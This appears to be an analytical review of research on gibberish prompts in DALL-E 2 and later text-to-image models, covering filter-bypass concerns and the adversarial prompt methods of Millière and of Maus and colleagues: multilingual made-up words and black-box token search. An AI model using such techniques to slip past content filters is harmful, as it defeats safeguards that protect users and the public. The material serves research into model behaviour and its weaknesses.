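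Critics soon reported that the effect could disappear in a longer prompt. Vice's *Image-Generating AI Keeps Doing Weird Stuff We Don't Understand* quotes the researcher Benjamin Hilton, who added "3D render" to the bug string and got sea creatures and rocks. The paper's abstract describes the strings as "often consistent in isolation" but only "sometimes" consistent in combination.

### Missing numbers

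Daras and Dimakis did not report how many pictures they generated for each prompt, so readers can't tell how precise "about half" is. DALL-E 2 produced ten pictures per prompt by default when Marcus and colleagues used it in April. If "about half" means five out of ten, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 19% to 81%. With 50 out of 100, it would run from about 40% to 60%.

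They also reported no control with random strings. Testing whether gibberish copied from DALL-E 2's own pictures is special requires comparing it with other gibberish, such as random letters or words a person made up. DALL-E 2 always returns a picture, so random strings would also produce pictures of something, and those might well be consistent too. Marcus and colleagues noticed that the ten pictures for a single prompt shared one artistic style even though the prompt didn't specify one. Pictures might likewise share a subject when the prompt leaves it open.

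A control is also useful because a model can give some answers more often than others when its input is meaningless, as Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier did. If DALL-E 2 often responds to meaningless input with animals, a string that produces animals needs no special explanation. A control would show how often meaningless strings produce them.

The third missing number is the success rate over all the strings they tried. Daras and Dimakis said that the method often fails to produce a robust string and that finding one took "a lot of experimentation", but they didn't say how much. If, hypothetically, one random string in twenty gave a consistent subject by luck, someone who tried 80 strings would expect to find four that did, as many as the table contains. Millière (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, judged that most of the gibberish in DALL-E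 2's pictures has no reliable link to any concept.

Selection of this kind seriously weakens the general claim that the writing in DALL-E 2's pictures has meaning, because readers never see the failures that count against it. It is a smaller problem for "Apoploe vesrreaitais". Once someone has picked out a string, every new batch of pictures is a fresh test of it, and this one kept producing birds or other flying things in several different prompts, which luck in the first batch would not explain.

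### Three claims

Daras and Dimakis made three claims that are easy to run together, although the evidence for them differs a lot.

The central claim, and the only one their experiments test, is that some strings have a consistent meaning for the model. The evidence is decent for "Apoploe vesrreaitais", mixed for the bug string, and hard to judge for the rest without counts. Outsiders could do little to check the claim at the time. The Conversation's *Do AI systems really have their own secret language* pointed out that June that only a handful of researchers and creative professionals had access to the model, and that people had picked the pictures they shared from a larger number.

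They also conjectured that the strings are adversarial examples for CLIP's text encoder. This would mean that the encoder gives "Apoploe vesrreaitais" an embedding close to that of "bird", although a human reader sees no connection. In terms of cosine similarity,

cos(E("Apoploe vesrreaitais"), E("bird"))

would be high compared with the same score for "car", "vegetables" and other unrelated words, where E(·) is the embedding that the encoder gives to a text. The check takes seconds for anyone who has the encoder. Daras and Dimakis had only DALL-E 2's pictures, so they could not run it on the model they were studying.

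If a prompt reliably produces pictures of birds, some part of the system between the tokenizer and the finished picture must be processing it like a prompt for birds. The conjecture is specifically that this happens in CLIP's text encoder, but the caption also reaches the prior and the decoder by other routes, so the pictures alone can't show which part is responsible.

"Adversarial example" is also used more loosely here than in the 2013 work on classifiers. Daras and Dimakis found the string in a picture and then discovered what it did. They did not slightly alter an existing input or search for a string that would produce birds.

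Daras and Dimakis also raised a security concern, writing that gibberish prompts "may be used to bypass" the filters that check prompts. They did not test this, and their published examples involve only vegetables, birds, bugs and seafood, which a filter would have no reason to block.

The worry that gibberish could bypass the filter was reasonable, because the filter seems to have been crude. Marcus and colleagues submitted a prompt about a donkey playing tug-of-war with an octopus, and DALL-E 2 rejected it with a policy violation warning. They suspected the word "war" was the cause, because a reworded prompt without it went through. A filter that checks for forbidden words would find none in "Apoploe vesrreaitais". A similar string that reliably produced violent pictures would also get through. OpenAI said on 18 May that it had improved its text filters, so the filter may have been less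 crude by the time the gibberish prompts were announced.

An attacker would still have trouble using this method. It starts with a prompt that names a subject, such as vegetables or whales, in the hope that the writing in the picture will relate to it. Someone looking for a string that produces violent pictures would presumably have to start with a prompt about violence, which the filter would check first. They could start with an innocent prompt and hope that a useful string turned up by accident, as the one for birds did, but that could take a very long time because the method gives no control over the subject and robust strings are rare. Millière concluded for similar reasons that the method was not a particularly worrying route to misuse, and looked for more dependable ways to make up words.

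Even a few working strings would justify a more general concern. If a harmless-looking nonsense word can reliably produce birds, however long it took to find, a developer can't assume that a prompt without recognisable words has no particular effect.

### From "secret language" to "hidden vocabulary"

The Twitter thread spread widely, and other researchers challenged it almost at once. Much of the criticism was about the phrase "secret language". A language has rules for combining words, so someone who knows the words and the rules can understand a new sentence. The thread offered a few strings with apparent meanings and a combination joined by an English verb. The Conversation noted that the gibberish words don't necessarily combine into coherent pictures, as one would expect of a real language, and tentatively suggested that "vocabulary" might be a more accurate term.

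After the criticism, the paper's title became *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*. "Vocabulary" is closer to what Daras and Dimakis had found, because it implies only a list of strings that each go with some kind of picture, not a grammar. In the limitations section, they acknowledge that the string for bugs works only about half the time and that robust strings are hard to find.

"Hidden vocabulary" is still a strong description. It suggests that the strings belong to a system the model has developed and that the method gradually uncovers it. Four strings found after a lot of trial and error could equally be isolated accidents with separate causes. The abstract qualifies the claim with "seems to have" and puts "(sometimes)" before the meaning of the bug string.

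The paper appeared later that year as a poster at a workshop on score-based methods, which include diffusion models, at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. Daras and Dimakis kept the new title and the hedged abstract for the workshop version. Daras's web page gives the title with "Hidden Vocabulary" but still uses the older wording, "the DALLE-2 language", in its description.

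## What the gibberish strings were: explanations and tests, 2022 to 2026

Two facts about the DALL-E 2 strings need explaining. "Apoploe vesrreaitais" repeatedly produced pictures of birds, although it means nothing. It also came from the text in one of the model's own pictures, which suggested to Daras and Dimakis that such text has a meaning. Explanations proposed in 2022 often addressed only one of these facts, so several of them could be true together.

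### A hidden vocabulary

In the most plausible version of the "hidden vocabulary" idea, the hidden words are misspellings of ordinary ones. CLIP responds in similar ways to a thing and to its written name, so the image embedding for a scene about vegetables may record that the word "vegetables" appears in the picture without recording how to spell it. The decoder then draws letters that look roughly right. If enough of the word survives, the text encoder may place the garbled version close to the original, and a user who types it back in will get vegetables.

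Daras and Dimakis looked for misspelt words from other languages among their strings and found none. Misspelling also can't explain their most reliable string, because nothing in a prompt about farmers and vegetables would lead the model to write a garbled "bird".

Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst, disputed the idea on Twitter within days. He repeated the whale experiment, asking for two whales talking about food, with subtitles. According to the science news site IFLScience, the first few pictures had no readable writing, so he kept going until one read "Evve waeles". Hilton took this for either nonsense or a corruption of "whales", and concluded that Daras "got lucky" when the text from his own whales produced pictures of food. One string can't show how often the method fails, but "waeles" looks like a misspelling of a word in the prompt.

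The bugs disappeared when Hilton added "3D render" to the bug string, and when he added "cartoons" he got grandmothers, according to HotHardware's *An Image Generation AI Created Its Own Secret Language*. A word for bugs should still produce bugs when "cartoons" is added, as "beetle" presumably would, so the bug string doesn't behave like a word. The bird string comes fairly close to behaving like one, since Daras and Dimakis got cartoon birds from "An image of a cartoon apoploe vesrreaitais".

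Daras answered the critics in another thread, which HotHardware quotes. He wrote that the vocabulary seemed robust in easy prompts, sometimes in neutral ones, and not in hard ones. He guessed that the strings leave the generator with low confidence, so that a small change to the prompt moves it in a random direction. He added that "Vicootes" means vegetables in some contexts and not in others, which conceded most of what Hilton had said about the bug string. Daras also argued that an adversarial attack needn't work every time, and that unpredictable behaviour in one case out of ten would still be a serious problem. That is a reason to take the strings seriously, but it isn't evidence that they are words.

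### Two kinds of chance

Vice reported that Hilton's best guess was "random chance", though he said "Apoploe vesrreaitais" might look like the Latin name of some birds or bugs. He also admitted it was "definitely weird" that the string produced birds every time.

Ten pictures in a row of things that fly would be strange only if each picture were an independent draw. In that case, if a fifth of all pictures from meaningless prompts showed something that flies, the probability of ten in a row would be 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million, which is too low for chance to be an acceptable explanation.

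But chance could also operate once per string. The text encoder always gives the same string the same embedding, so whatever subject that embedding happens to produce, it will tend to produce again. On this view, "Apoploe vesrreaitais" is associated with birds rather than boats by accident, and the repetition needs no explanation beyond the lucky choice of that string from all those that might have been tried.

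Joscha Bach (2022), a cognitive scientist, made roughly this argument in a thread on 31 May. He accepted that the string produces birds and said the effect was not a hoax, but he called its connection to the writing in DALL-E 2's pictures "spurious". He argued that the model pieces letters together the way it pieces together parts of a scene, and isn't precise enough to spell consistently. Its writing somewhat resembles what the prompt asks for, but comes out different every time. He concluded that the "secret words" are just random strings, which can point to consistent regions of the embedding space.

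DALL-E 2 samples an image embedding and then removes noise to produce a picture, rather than adjusting a picture until its measured similarity to the text peaks, as Bach describes. His argument doesn't depend on this difference, because it only requires that a string consistently lead to a particular region of the space.

If Bach was right, a string from some entirely different place should work as well as one copied from a DALL-E 2 picture.

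### Janelle Shane's trials

In *Reading tea leaves*, on the blog AI Weirdness, Janelle Shane gave DALL-E 2 the string "wltlttf", a garbled name from an early neural network she had used to invent paint colours. DALL-E 2 returned a set of crisp, identifiable pictures. Shane pointed out that getting clear images from a piece of DALL-E 2's gibberish therefore doesn't distinguish it from random text.

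Her other trials followed Daras and Dimakis's procedure, with several starting prompts.

| What Shane asked for | String she copied | What it gave as a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A message in the tea leaves at the bottom of a cup | Te at Ecnge | Cups of tea, tea growing in mountains, a stork |
| The complete set of Lucky Charms marshmallow shapes | lramioicss | One picture with marshmallows, five more that might count as collections of foods |
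| The same | crammmuts | Food, often in small round pieces or in bowls |
| The same | Hamarkys | Food |
| A list of common mammals | cnlomeno | Pieces of food, grand architecture |
| The same | Callmas | Snails, pinecones, walnuts |

Shane guessed that the writing is not random, while stressing that her experiments were neither systematic nor statistically significant. "Te at Ecnge" is her best example, and it has most of the word "tea" in it. It fits the bad-spelling account very well. (On another attempt, the tea leaves gave her strings that led to energy drinks or plates of food.)

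Shane's marshmallow strings produced food, but so did a string from the list of mammals and words she copied from a picture of a robot talking about language. The apparent successes may have occurred only because DALL-E 2 tends to draw food when given a meaningless word, which would also explain the seafood that Daras and Dimakis got from the words in their picture of whales. Shane ran too few trials to show how strong that tendency is.

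### Pieces of real words

Bach's argument doesn't explain why a particular string produces images of one thing rather than another. The way the tokenizer splits the string partly explains this. Millière ran the bird string through CLIP's tokenizer and found that "Apoploe" shares its initial tokens with the Latin names of two bird families, Apodidae (the swifts) and Ploceidae (the weavers). Judging by the spelling, the shared pieces are "apo" and "plo". Captions of bird photographs on the internet often include the Latin name, so the encoder may have learned to associate these pieces with birds.

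The tokenizer tends to keep common words such as "apocalypse" and "apology" whole, so the encoder doesn't receive "apo" as a separate piece in those words. It receives the fragment mainly in rarer words, and a good share of those are scientific names. The explanation is therefore more plausible than it first looks, given how many words begin with "apo".

Millière proposed this only as a possible part of the cause, and didn't test it on this string. A useful test would have been to prompt the model with "Apoploe" alone, "vesrreaitais" alone, and some new nonsense beginning with the same two fragments. If the fragments cause the bird images, "Apoploe" and the new nonsense should produce birds, and "vesrreaitais" should not. Millière's made-up words, assembled from pieces of real ones, are better evidence that fragments can steer the model.

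The Conversation noted that removing single characters from the gibberish seemed to corrupt the pictures in very specific ways, and took this as a sign that none of the explanations was complete. The effect seems to me to fit the fragment explanation at least as well. Removing the first "o" from "Apoploe" leaves "Apploe", which the tokenizer may well split into different pieces with their own associations.

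The bug string produces bugs only about half the time, so it needs a slightly different explanation. *DALL·E 2's Emergent Vocabulary* relays a suggestion that the string's fragments appeared in the training data with bugs half the time and with various other animals the rest of the time. Nobody outside OpenAI could check this because the training data were not public.

Research on newer generators gives the fragment account limited support. In *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) replaced each token's vector with an average of that token's vectors from unrelated sentences. This removes the context the encoder adds from the particular prompt and keeps only what the token contributes in general. Stable Diffusion 3 and two FLUX models still produced good pictures for many simple prompts, so a fragment's general associations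 can evidently determine much of a picture without context from the rest of the prompt.

For harder prompts, the generators also needed the encoder to merge neighbouring fragments into a word. "Housework" and "workhouse" both split into "house" and "work", and a model that receives only the separate pieces can't distinguish them. With a nonsense word, the encoder has no learned word to merge the pieces into, so the result is hard to predict from the pieces. Spingarn and colleagues left misspelt and rare words out of their tests because the generators often failed on them even with the full embeddings.

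### Strings that land between known words

A string made of pieces from several words could have an embedding somewhere between theirs. In *Investigating Conceptual Blending of a Diffusion Model for Improving Nonword-to-Image Generation*, Matsuhira, Kastner and colleagues (2024) measured what Stable Diffusion 1.4 generates from such embeddings.

They took 1,000 common English nouns that are easy to picture, drew 1,000 random pairs, and mixed the two embeddings in each pair:

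e = r · e(A) + (1 − r) · e(B)

Here e(A) and e(B) are the text embeddings for "a photo of a" followed by each noun, and r is the weight on the first noun, from 0.1 to 0.9. They generated ten pictures from each mixture and counted a noun as visible if the CLIP similarity between picture and noun exceeded 0.15. They had set that threshold by comparing 10,000 matching pairs of pictures and texts with mismatched ones.

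| Weight on noun A | Both nouns together in at least two of ten pictures | Each noun in at least two of ten pictures, together or not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14.3% of pairs | 15.2% |
| 0.3 | 34.8% | 41.1% |
| 0.5 | 62.1% | 86.2% |
| 0.7 | 41.6% | 47.2% |
| 0.9 | 25.7% | 26.5% |

The model sometimes drew a calf in a cave at the point halfway between "calf" and "cave", and it drew something like an armoured spider halfway between "armour" and "spider". So most points between two words produce recognisable images. When one noun had most of the weight, its subject nearly always appeared and the other was often missing.

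This makes it much less surprising that gibberish gives clear pictures. A string's embedding may only need to be near that of "bird" to produce birds. The bug string's behaviour also resembles the right-hand column, where some pictures show one subject and some the other. An embedding between "bug" and other animals could give bugs in half the pictures without the string meaning "bug". If a string's embedding is near such a halfway point, adding "3D render" could easily shift it towards something else, which is close to what Daras suggested about small changes.

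Extending these results to gibberish is an inference, however, because Matsuhira and colleagues calculated points exactly on the line between two real nouns, and a nonsense string may lie far from any such line. Their detector, CLIP, is also imperfect. When a noun had only a tenth of the weight, CLIP still found it in at least two pictures for 15% to 27% of pairs, and some of these detections may be wrong.

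### Sound symbolism and "Crungus"

In June 2022, the comedian Guy Kelly typed "crungus" into a freely available image generator, which produced a picture of a monster. He told IFLScience that he enjoys making up words that evoke the feeling of a thing, and that he wanted to try names that sounded to him like a monster. Unlike the DALL-E 2 strings, "crungus" was a word a person had made up to suggest something, and the picture roughly matched what he intended.

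In a well-known example of the same thing from psychology, most people shown a spiky shape and a round one call the spiky one "kiki" and the round one "bouba". In *Kiki or Bouba?*, Alper and Averbuch-Elor (2023) tested whether CLIP and Stable Diffusion share this preference. They built 648 nonsense words, half from letters with "sharp" sounds (such as "kitaki") and half from letters with "round" ones (such as "bodubo"). They scored each word by how far its embedding lay towards adjectives like "spiky" and away from adjectives like "plump".

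A randomly chosen sharp word scores higher than a randomly chosen round word 77% of the time in CLIP and 74% of the time in Stable Diffusion, where chance would be 50%. People could also detect the effect in pictures made from "kiki" and "bouba", which 100 participants matched to the right word 73% of the time. With other nonsense words from the set, 75 participants were right only 55% of the time, so the effect in these tests is weak for most words.

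It may also have little to do with sound. CLIP processes text and images, not audio, and Alper and Averbuch-Elor leave open whether the models memorised links between letters and shapes. *What does Kiki look like?* (2024) found that CLIP showed the preference in some tests but not others, and pointed out that programs trained only on text can learn such patterns, because related English words often share letters. In *Cross-modal Associations in Vision and Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, Shahrasbi and Verhoef (2025) followed the human experiments more closely, counting a success only when CLIP matched both the round and the jagged picture of a pair correctly. CLIP did so reliably for real adjectives, about 80% of the time, but not for nonsense words.

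Kouwenhoven and colleagues also describe a Japanese replication of Alper and Averbuch-Elor's work, which found no such effect in Japanese models. People associate "p" with sharpness, but in Japanese it begins several words for round things, such as "pocha-pocha", meaning chubby. If a model's associations follow the vocabulary of its training language instead of the sounds, then sound symbolism is mostly another case of the fragment explanation, in which a nonsense word takes on some of the meaning of the real words it resembles. Alper and Averbuch-Elor saw this most plainly when nonsense words that looked like English ones produced images of the corresponding objects.

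### Fraser's experiment

The largest test with proper controls came in February. *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Fraser, 2026) investigated whether "Crungus" worked because of its parts. "Cr-" begins "crash" and "crumble", "-ung-" occurs in "fungus" and "dungeon", and "-us" is a common ending in Latin species names. Linguists call a cluster of sounds that recurs in words with related meanings a phonestheme.

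Fraser built 200 nonsense words by joining such beginnings, middles and endings, leaving out any that were in an English dictionary. For comparison, he used 100 random pronounceable strings like "diwoz", 50 strings of consonants like "nkblq", and four known words: "crungus", "goblin", "fungus" and "mushroom". He generated 16 pictures for each of the 354 strings with Stable Diffusion 1.5, or 5,664 in all. He used the same 16 seeds, the numbers that fix the starting noise, for every string.

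To measure consistency, Fraser computed a CLIP embedding for every picture and found its nearest neighbour among all the others. The purity of a string is

purity = (pictures whose nearest neighbour comes from the same string) / 16

A string's purity is the fraction of its 16 pictures that are closest to another picture from the same string. If five of them are, the purity is 5/16, or 0.31.

| Type of string | Number | Mean purity | Median purity | Purity of 1 |
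|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built from phonesthemes | 200 | 0.371 | 0.313 | 7 |
| Random, pronounceable | 100 | 0.209 | 0.063 | 2 |
| Consonants only | 50 | 0.141 | 0 | 1 |
| Known words | 4 | 0.672 | 0.688 | 1 |

The gap between the phonestheme words and the random pronounceable strings is moderate, at 0.55 standard deviations. If the two groups didn't really differ, a gap this large would turn up only about once in 100,000 experiments. The phonestheme words also scored higher than the consonant strings, by 0.79 standard deviations.

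Fraser found no significant difference between the pronounceable strings and the consonants (p = 0.158) and concluded that being pronounceable doesn't help. That conclusion is too strong, because with groups this small, his figures are compatible with anything from no advantage to one of about 0.16, as large as the advantage he found for phonesthemes.

A comparison with chance is more useful for the DALL-E 2 dispute. If strings had no effect on the pictures, a picture's nearest neighbour would come from the same string about 15 times in 5,663, a purity of about 0.003. The consonant strings averaged roughly 50 times that. Most of them gave far from consistent results, but even strings like "nkblq" had some influence on Stable Diffusion's pictures, much as Bach had argued.

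#### The perfect scorers

Fraser then checked every string with a purity of 1 for links to something real. Both random pronounceable strings had such links, one to gopis, the milkmaids of Hindu tradition, and the other to Coxen's fig parrot, an Australian bird. Of the seven phonestheme words, he ruled out "drudgea" (the Drudge Report, a news site), "skogum" ("skog" is Swedish for forest), "crashor" and "groomus". The remaining three were "snudgeoid", which produced robots, "crashax", which produced dune buggies, and "broomix", which produced characters in the style of French and Belgian comics. Fraser attributed the result for the consonant string, "wtxmtb", to an accident of the tokenizer.

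He applied the rule inconsistently. He rejected "crashor" because it contains "crash" and "groomus" because it contains "groom", but accepted "crashax", which also contains "crash", and "broomix", which contains "broom". Applying the rule consistently would leave "snudgeoid" as the only unexplained perfect score among 200 phonestheme words, compared with one among 150 random strings.

The same problem affects the averages, because Fraser checked only the strings with perfect scores. His lists can combine "sk-" with "-unk-" and "sl-" with "-oth-", and about a quarter of the possible beginning-middle pairs are English words. A string like "skunkoid" isn't in the dictionary, but if it consistently produced images of skunks, that wouldn't be evidence of sound symbolism.

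Complete words inside the strings probably don't explain the whole effect. The beginning "sl-" forms more complete words than any other, yet strings starting with it had the second-lowest average, at 0.324. "Scr-" forms almost none, and its strings averaged 0.350, well above the random strings. But endings such as "-oid" and "-ling" carry meaning in English regardless of their sound, so fragments of real words remain a simpler explanation than sound.

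Purity is also an odd measure of consistency, because a low score can mean either that a string's pictures vary or only that other strings produce similar ones. Two strings that both reliably gave birds could lower each other's scores, since a bird from one might be closest to a bird from the other. CLIP's similarity scores also may not match human judgments. Fraser acknowledges that human judges would strengthen the result, and that he can't rule out captions containing his invented words in the training data.

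One author ran the experiment on one model, released in 2022, and nobody knows whether the effect holds in current generators. "Mushroom" was the only known word to get a perfect score, so "Crungus" fell short of one. None of the strings came from DALL-E 2's pictures, so the experiment is evidence about why nonsense prompts can work, but not about whether the text in those pictures had a meaning.

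### How many strings one has to try

Fraser's controls do supply a number that the 2022 argument lacked. Among his random strings, 3 out of 150 had perfect purity, or 2%. If each string has a probability p of giving consistent pictures, the probability of finding at least one in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.02 and n = 50, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. It rises to 87% after 100 tries and 98% after 200, so someone who experiments for an afternoon should expect to find a string that works.

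The 2% figure is rough, because three successes in 150 are compatible with a true rate between about 0.7% and 5.7%. Over that range, the probability of at least one success in 50 tries runs from 30% to 95%. The figure also comes from a different model and a strict standard. A person looking over ten pictures would probably call a string consistent even if several of them failed Fraser's test, which would raise the rate. However, the three successes include two strings that turned out to be real words, and the rate would be lower without them.

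A string is much less likely to match the prompt it came from by luck. If one subject in twenty would count as a match, the probability per string falls to 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, and 50 tries succeed only about 5% of the time. A good record of matches, with the criteria fixed beforehand, would therefore have been strong evidence that the writing carries meaning. Daras and Dimakis don't have such a record. The more subjects an experimenter accepts as a match, the closer the chance of success in 50 tries gets to 64%.

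Selection can explain how a string like "Apoploe vesrreaitais" was found, and a fixed embedding can explain why it kept working. The shared fragments may explain why the images showed birds. Most likely, some of the writing in the pictures was misspelt English and most of it was noise.

### What can still be tested

Nobody outside OpenAI can now run the missing controls on DALL-E 2. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, OpenAI notified developers on 14 November 2025 and shut off API access on 12 May 2026. Tom's Guide's *You have until August 30 to save your ChatGPT DALL-E images* reported that the separate DALL-E tool in ChatGPT was due to close on 30 August 2026. Outsiders never had the model's weights, so they can't run their own copy.

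Some tests remain possible on related models. OpenAI published smaller versions of CLIP, so anyone can compare the embedding of "Apoploe vesrreaitais" with those of "bird" and a few hundred other nouns, although the result might not hold for DALL-E 2's larger version. Researchers could also copy every readable string from the DALL-E 2 pictures that people posted in 2022, scramble each one's letters to make a control, and run both sets through Stable Diffusion. Judges could then describe each picture without knowing which set it came from. If pictures made from the original strings matched the prompts behind the DALL-E 2 pictures more often than those made from the scrambled strings, the writing would have carried some meaning.

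Repeating the original procedure on a current generator is less promising. The procedure needs writing that is clear enough to copy but too garbled to read, which DALL-E 2 often produced. AI Weirdness described its text as "legible but mangled". DALL-E 3 could apparently still produce such writing. In an informal trial on the software company Weaviate's blog, the farmers prompt gave gibberish even with a request for English subtitles. But if a generator spells properly, the farmers' subtitles might read "These carrots look good", and submitting that sentence will give carrots because it mentions them. An experimenter could ask for nonsense writing instead, but the strings would then be words invented on request, not failed attempts at spelling something.

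## Made-up words and prompts found by querying, 2022 and 2023

Daras and Dimakis copied gibberish from a picture and only afterwards learned that it produced pictures of birds when used as a prompt. In August 2022, Millière instead chose a subject first and then made up a word for it. In *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models*, Maus, Wong and colleagues (2023) automated the search with a program that proposes prompts, scores the resulting pictures and uses the scores to propose better prompts. Neither method needs the generator's weights, so in principle both can be used on any service that accepts prompts and returns pictures.

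### Words joined from several languages

Millière called his main method macaronic prompting, after an old term for writing that mixes languages. Image generators learn from captions collected on the internet, and some of those captions are in German, French or Spanish even if the developers never planned for it. A model can therefore associate pieces of foreign words with the things those words name. To exploit this, Millière took the word for a subject in several languages, cut out a piece of each, and joined the pieces. For birds, he used these:

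| Piece | Source word | Language |
|---|---|---|
| ucc | uccelli | Italian |
| oise | oiseaux | French |
| gel | Vögel | German |
| jaros | pájaros | Spanish |

The result is "uccoisegeljaros", and DALL-E 2 drew birds when he submitted it.

He had expected the pieces to work because the tokenizer would recognise them, but he found he could cut the words almost anywhere. "Voiscellpajaraux" and "oisvogajaro" do not follow the tokenizer's boundaries, yet they produced images of birds just as well. This counts slightly against the idea that shared tokens explain everything, although the tokenizer splits each new word afresh, and "voiscellpajaraux" contains most of the Spanish word in one stretch.

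The method also worked for other subjects. "Insekafetti" produced images of bugs, "coniglapkaninc" rabbits, and "avflugzereo" planes. Millière also made a word for exasperation, "exaspenttausacion", and used it in a prompt about an exasperated man.

He also placed the words in English sentences and reported some success. The prompt "A farpapmaripterling lands on a feuerpompbomber" was meant to produce a butterfly landing on a firefighter. This is a better test than the example of birds eating bugs in the DALL-E 2 paper, because the word "lands" doesn't suggest a firefighter and few pictures of butterflies contain one.

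Some readers can tell what such a word refers to more easily than others. "Insekafetti" immediately suggests insects, and anyone who knows a little Spanish might recognize the word for birds in "voiscellpajaraux". Millière suggested that using pieces from less familiar languages would make the words harder to decode, especially as developers train generators on captions in more languages.

### Words that resemble a type of name

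Millière's other method, evocative prompting, uses invented words that look like the names used in some field but need not contain any piece of a real word for the subject. Invented two-part Latin names, styled like species names, produced pictures of organisms. "Woldenbüchel" produced scenes like a German or Austrian village, and "Valtorigiano" produced an old Italian town.

The method offers much less control than joining real words, since a Latin ending may suggest a living thing but doesn't specify which one. Millière could narrow the result by mixing in English, but this made the prompt easy to read. "Watosus swimensis" produced aquatic animals, and "Flyosus wingensis" produced flying insects. Someone who wanted birds would have had to try other words.

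Fraser's later experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.5 roughly tests the effect of Latin endings. His 24 invented words ending in "-us" had an average purity, his measure of consistency, of 0.445, while the 28 ending in "-um", also a Latin ending, averaged 0.299. With so few words, the gap could be chance. Both groups scored above the random pronounceable strings (0.209), but their beginnings came from suggestive English sounds, so the higher scores can't be attributed to the endings alone. High purity also doesn't mean that the pictures show organisms.

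### What carried over to DALL-E mini

Millière tried some of the words on DALL-E mini, a separate model despite its name. It doesn't use diffusion, was trained on different data, and has a different tokenizer. A word that works on both DALL-E mini and DALL-E 2 probably doesn't depend on a quirk of CLIP's tokenizer.

| Prompt | DALL-E 2 | DALL-E mini |
|---|---|---|
| maripofarterling | Butterflies | Butterflies |
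| farpapmaripterling | Butterflies | Mushrooms |
| voiscellpajaraux | Birds | Houses |
| eidelucertlagarzard | Lizards | Houses |
| Beaussoncour | A historic French town | Portraits in a 17th-century French style |

The two made-up words for butterfly both combine pieces of the Italian, Spanish and German words, but the one that failed also includes a piece of the French "papillon". That small difference gave no reason to expect mushrooms, and Millière acknowledged that it is hard to predict how a given model will respond to a given word.

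He suggested that the houses might be a success of the other method, since French-looking words had produced French-looking architecture. That may be true, but it reclassifies a failure as a success after the picture is known. The same freedom to reinterpret results weakened the evidence from the farmers and the whales.

Millière also suspected that larger models are more susceptible, because some words worked on DALL-E 2 but not on DALL-E mini, and he saw no case of the reverse. This comparison can't settle the question, because the two models also differ in design, data and tokenizer. If he developed the words on DALL-E 2 and then tried them on DALL-E mini, the order of the tests would explain why he found none that worked only on DALL-E mini.

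All of these results are sample pictures, typically four for each prompt, and Millière gave no success rates. He said he had not hand-picked the pictures for the additional subjects, which removes one kind of selection. Readers still don't know how many made-up words he tried and discarded, or what random strings of the same length would have produced. Even so, the method is more convincing than copying gibberish from pictures, because he chose the subject before he saw the result.

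Later work on another generator suggests that not every unfamiliar word has its own meaning for a model. In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2025) studied what Midjourney does with terms it doesn't seem to recognise. The Tagalog word "pagpag", for a dish made from scavenged leftovers, could produce a painting of a woman with a cloud over her face, and unrelated prompts gave nearly the same picture. Simonen and colleagues also found such "default images" in ordinary use, by grouping more than 750,000 Midjourney images by appearance and looking for groups whose prompts had little in common.

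A made-up word can therefore give consistent pictures simply because the generator is producing a default image. Fraser's purity score screens out such cases, since a default image would closely resemble pictures from other strings. Millière's examples pass an informal version of this check, because his words for birds, rabbits and planes produced different things.

### An adversarial prompt as an optimisation problem

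Maus and colleagues cited "Apoploe vesrreaitais" as an example of strange behaviour and asked how an attacker could find such prompts for a chosen purpose. Earlier attacks on text started from a clean example and altered it. A prompt has no clean original, because the user writes it from scratch, so they defined an adversarial prompt by what it produces:

p* = the prompt p in P that minimises E[ ℓ(R) ], where R is a picture generated from p

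P is the set of prompts the attacker may use. The loss ℓ is low when a picture shows what the attacker wants, and E is the average over all the pictures the model might generate from p. Nobody can compute that average exactly, so the program generates five pictures and uses their mean loss.

For pictures, the loss came from ResNet18, a small standard image classifier:

ℓ(R) = −log(probability that the classifier gives to the target)

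If the target is "dog" and the classifier assigns it a probability of 90%, the loss is about 0.11. At 1%, the loss is about 4.6. Four pictures at 90% and one at 1% have a mean loss of 1.01, while five pictures at 40% have a mean loss of 0.92. The search therefore favours prompts that avoid very low probabilities over prompts that usually succeed but occasionally fail badly.

By itself, the definition would make "dog" an excellent adversarial prompt for dogs. Whether a solution is interesting depends on P, and Maus and colleagues used three versions of it as their threat models:

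- **Unrestricted prompts.** The attacker may use any tokens, including the name of the target.
- **Restricted prompts.** The attacker may not use tokens related to the target. For dogs, this excludes "puppy", "labrador" and dog emojis.
- **Restricted prepending.** The same exclusions apply, and the attacker may only place tokens in front of a fixed sentence about something else, such as "a picture of a mountain".

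Their best-known example comes from the prepending task. Given the prompt "turbo lhaff✓ a picture of a mountain", Stable Diffusion consistently produced images of dogs, though none of the added tokens produced a dog on its own. Unlike "Apoploe vesrreaitais", this prompt would lead a reader to expect a particular image, a mountain, because it still contains the full original phrase.

Maus and colleagues submitted each of the roughly 50,000 tokens as a prompt by itself to decide which were related to a target. They excluded any that gave the target a log probability above −3, or about 5%. This tested the images a token produced rather than its meaning, and some words that suggest the target were not excluded. The search added "pegasus yorkshire wwii taken" to "a picture of the ocean" to get aircraft, and a person could guess why "wwii" is associated with planes. For ballplayers, it added "fiji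 players hormoncaine" to the mountain sentence. The connection is much harder to guess for "Louisiana argon hilton deta", which produced lizards.

### Searching among tokens without gradients

The prompts had four free tokens. With 50,000 choices for each, there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible prompts, far too many to try. A black-box attacker also can't use gradients to pick out promising replacements.

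Maus and colleagues searched among vectors instead. Each token has an embedding of 768 numbers, so four tokens make a list of 3,072. The program proposes any list of that length, cuts it into four vectors, and replaces each vector e with the nearest real token:

proj(e) = the allowed token t that minimises ‖g(t) − e‖

where g(t) is the embedding of token t and ‖·‖ is ordinary distance. They called this token space projection. The generator receives only the resulting text.

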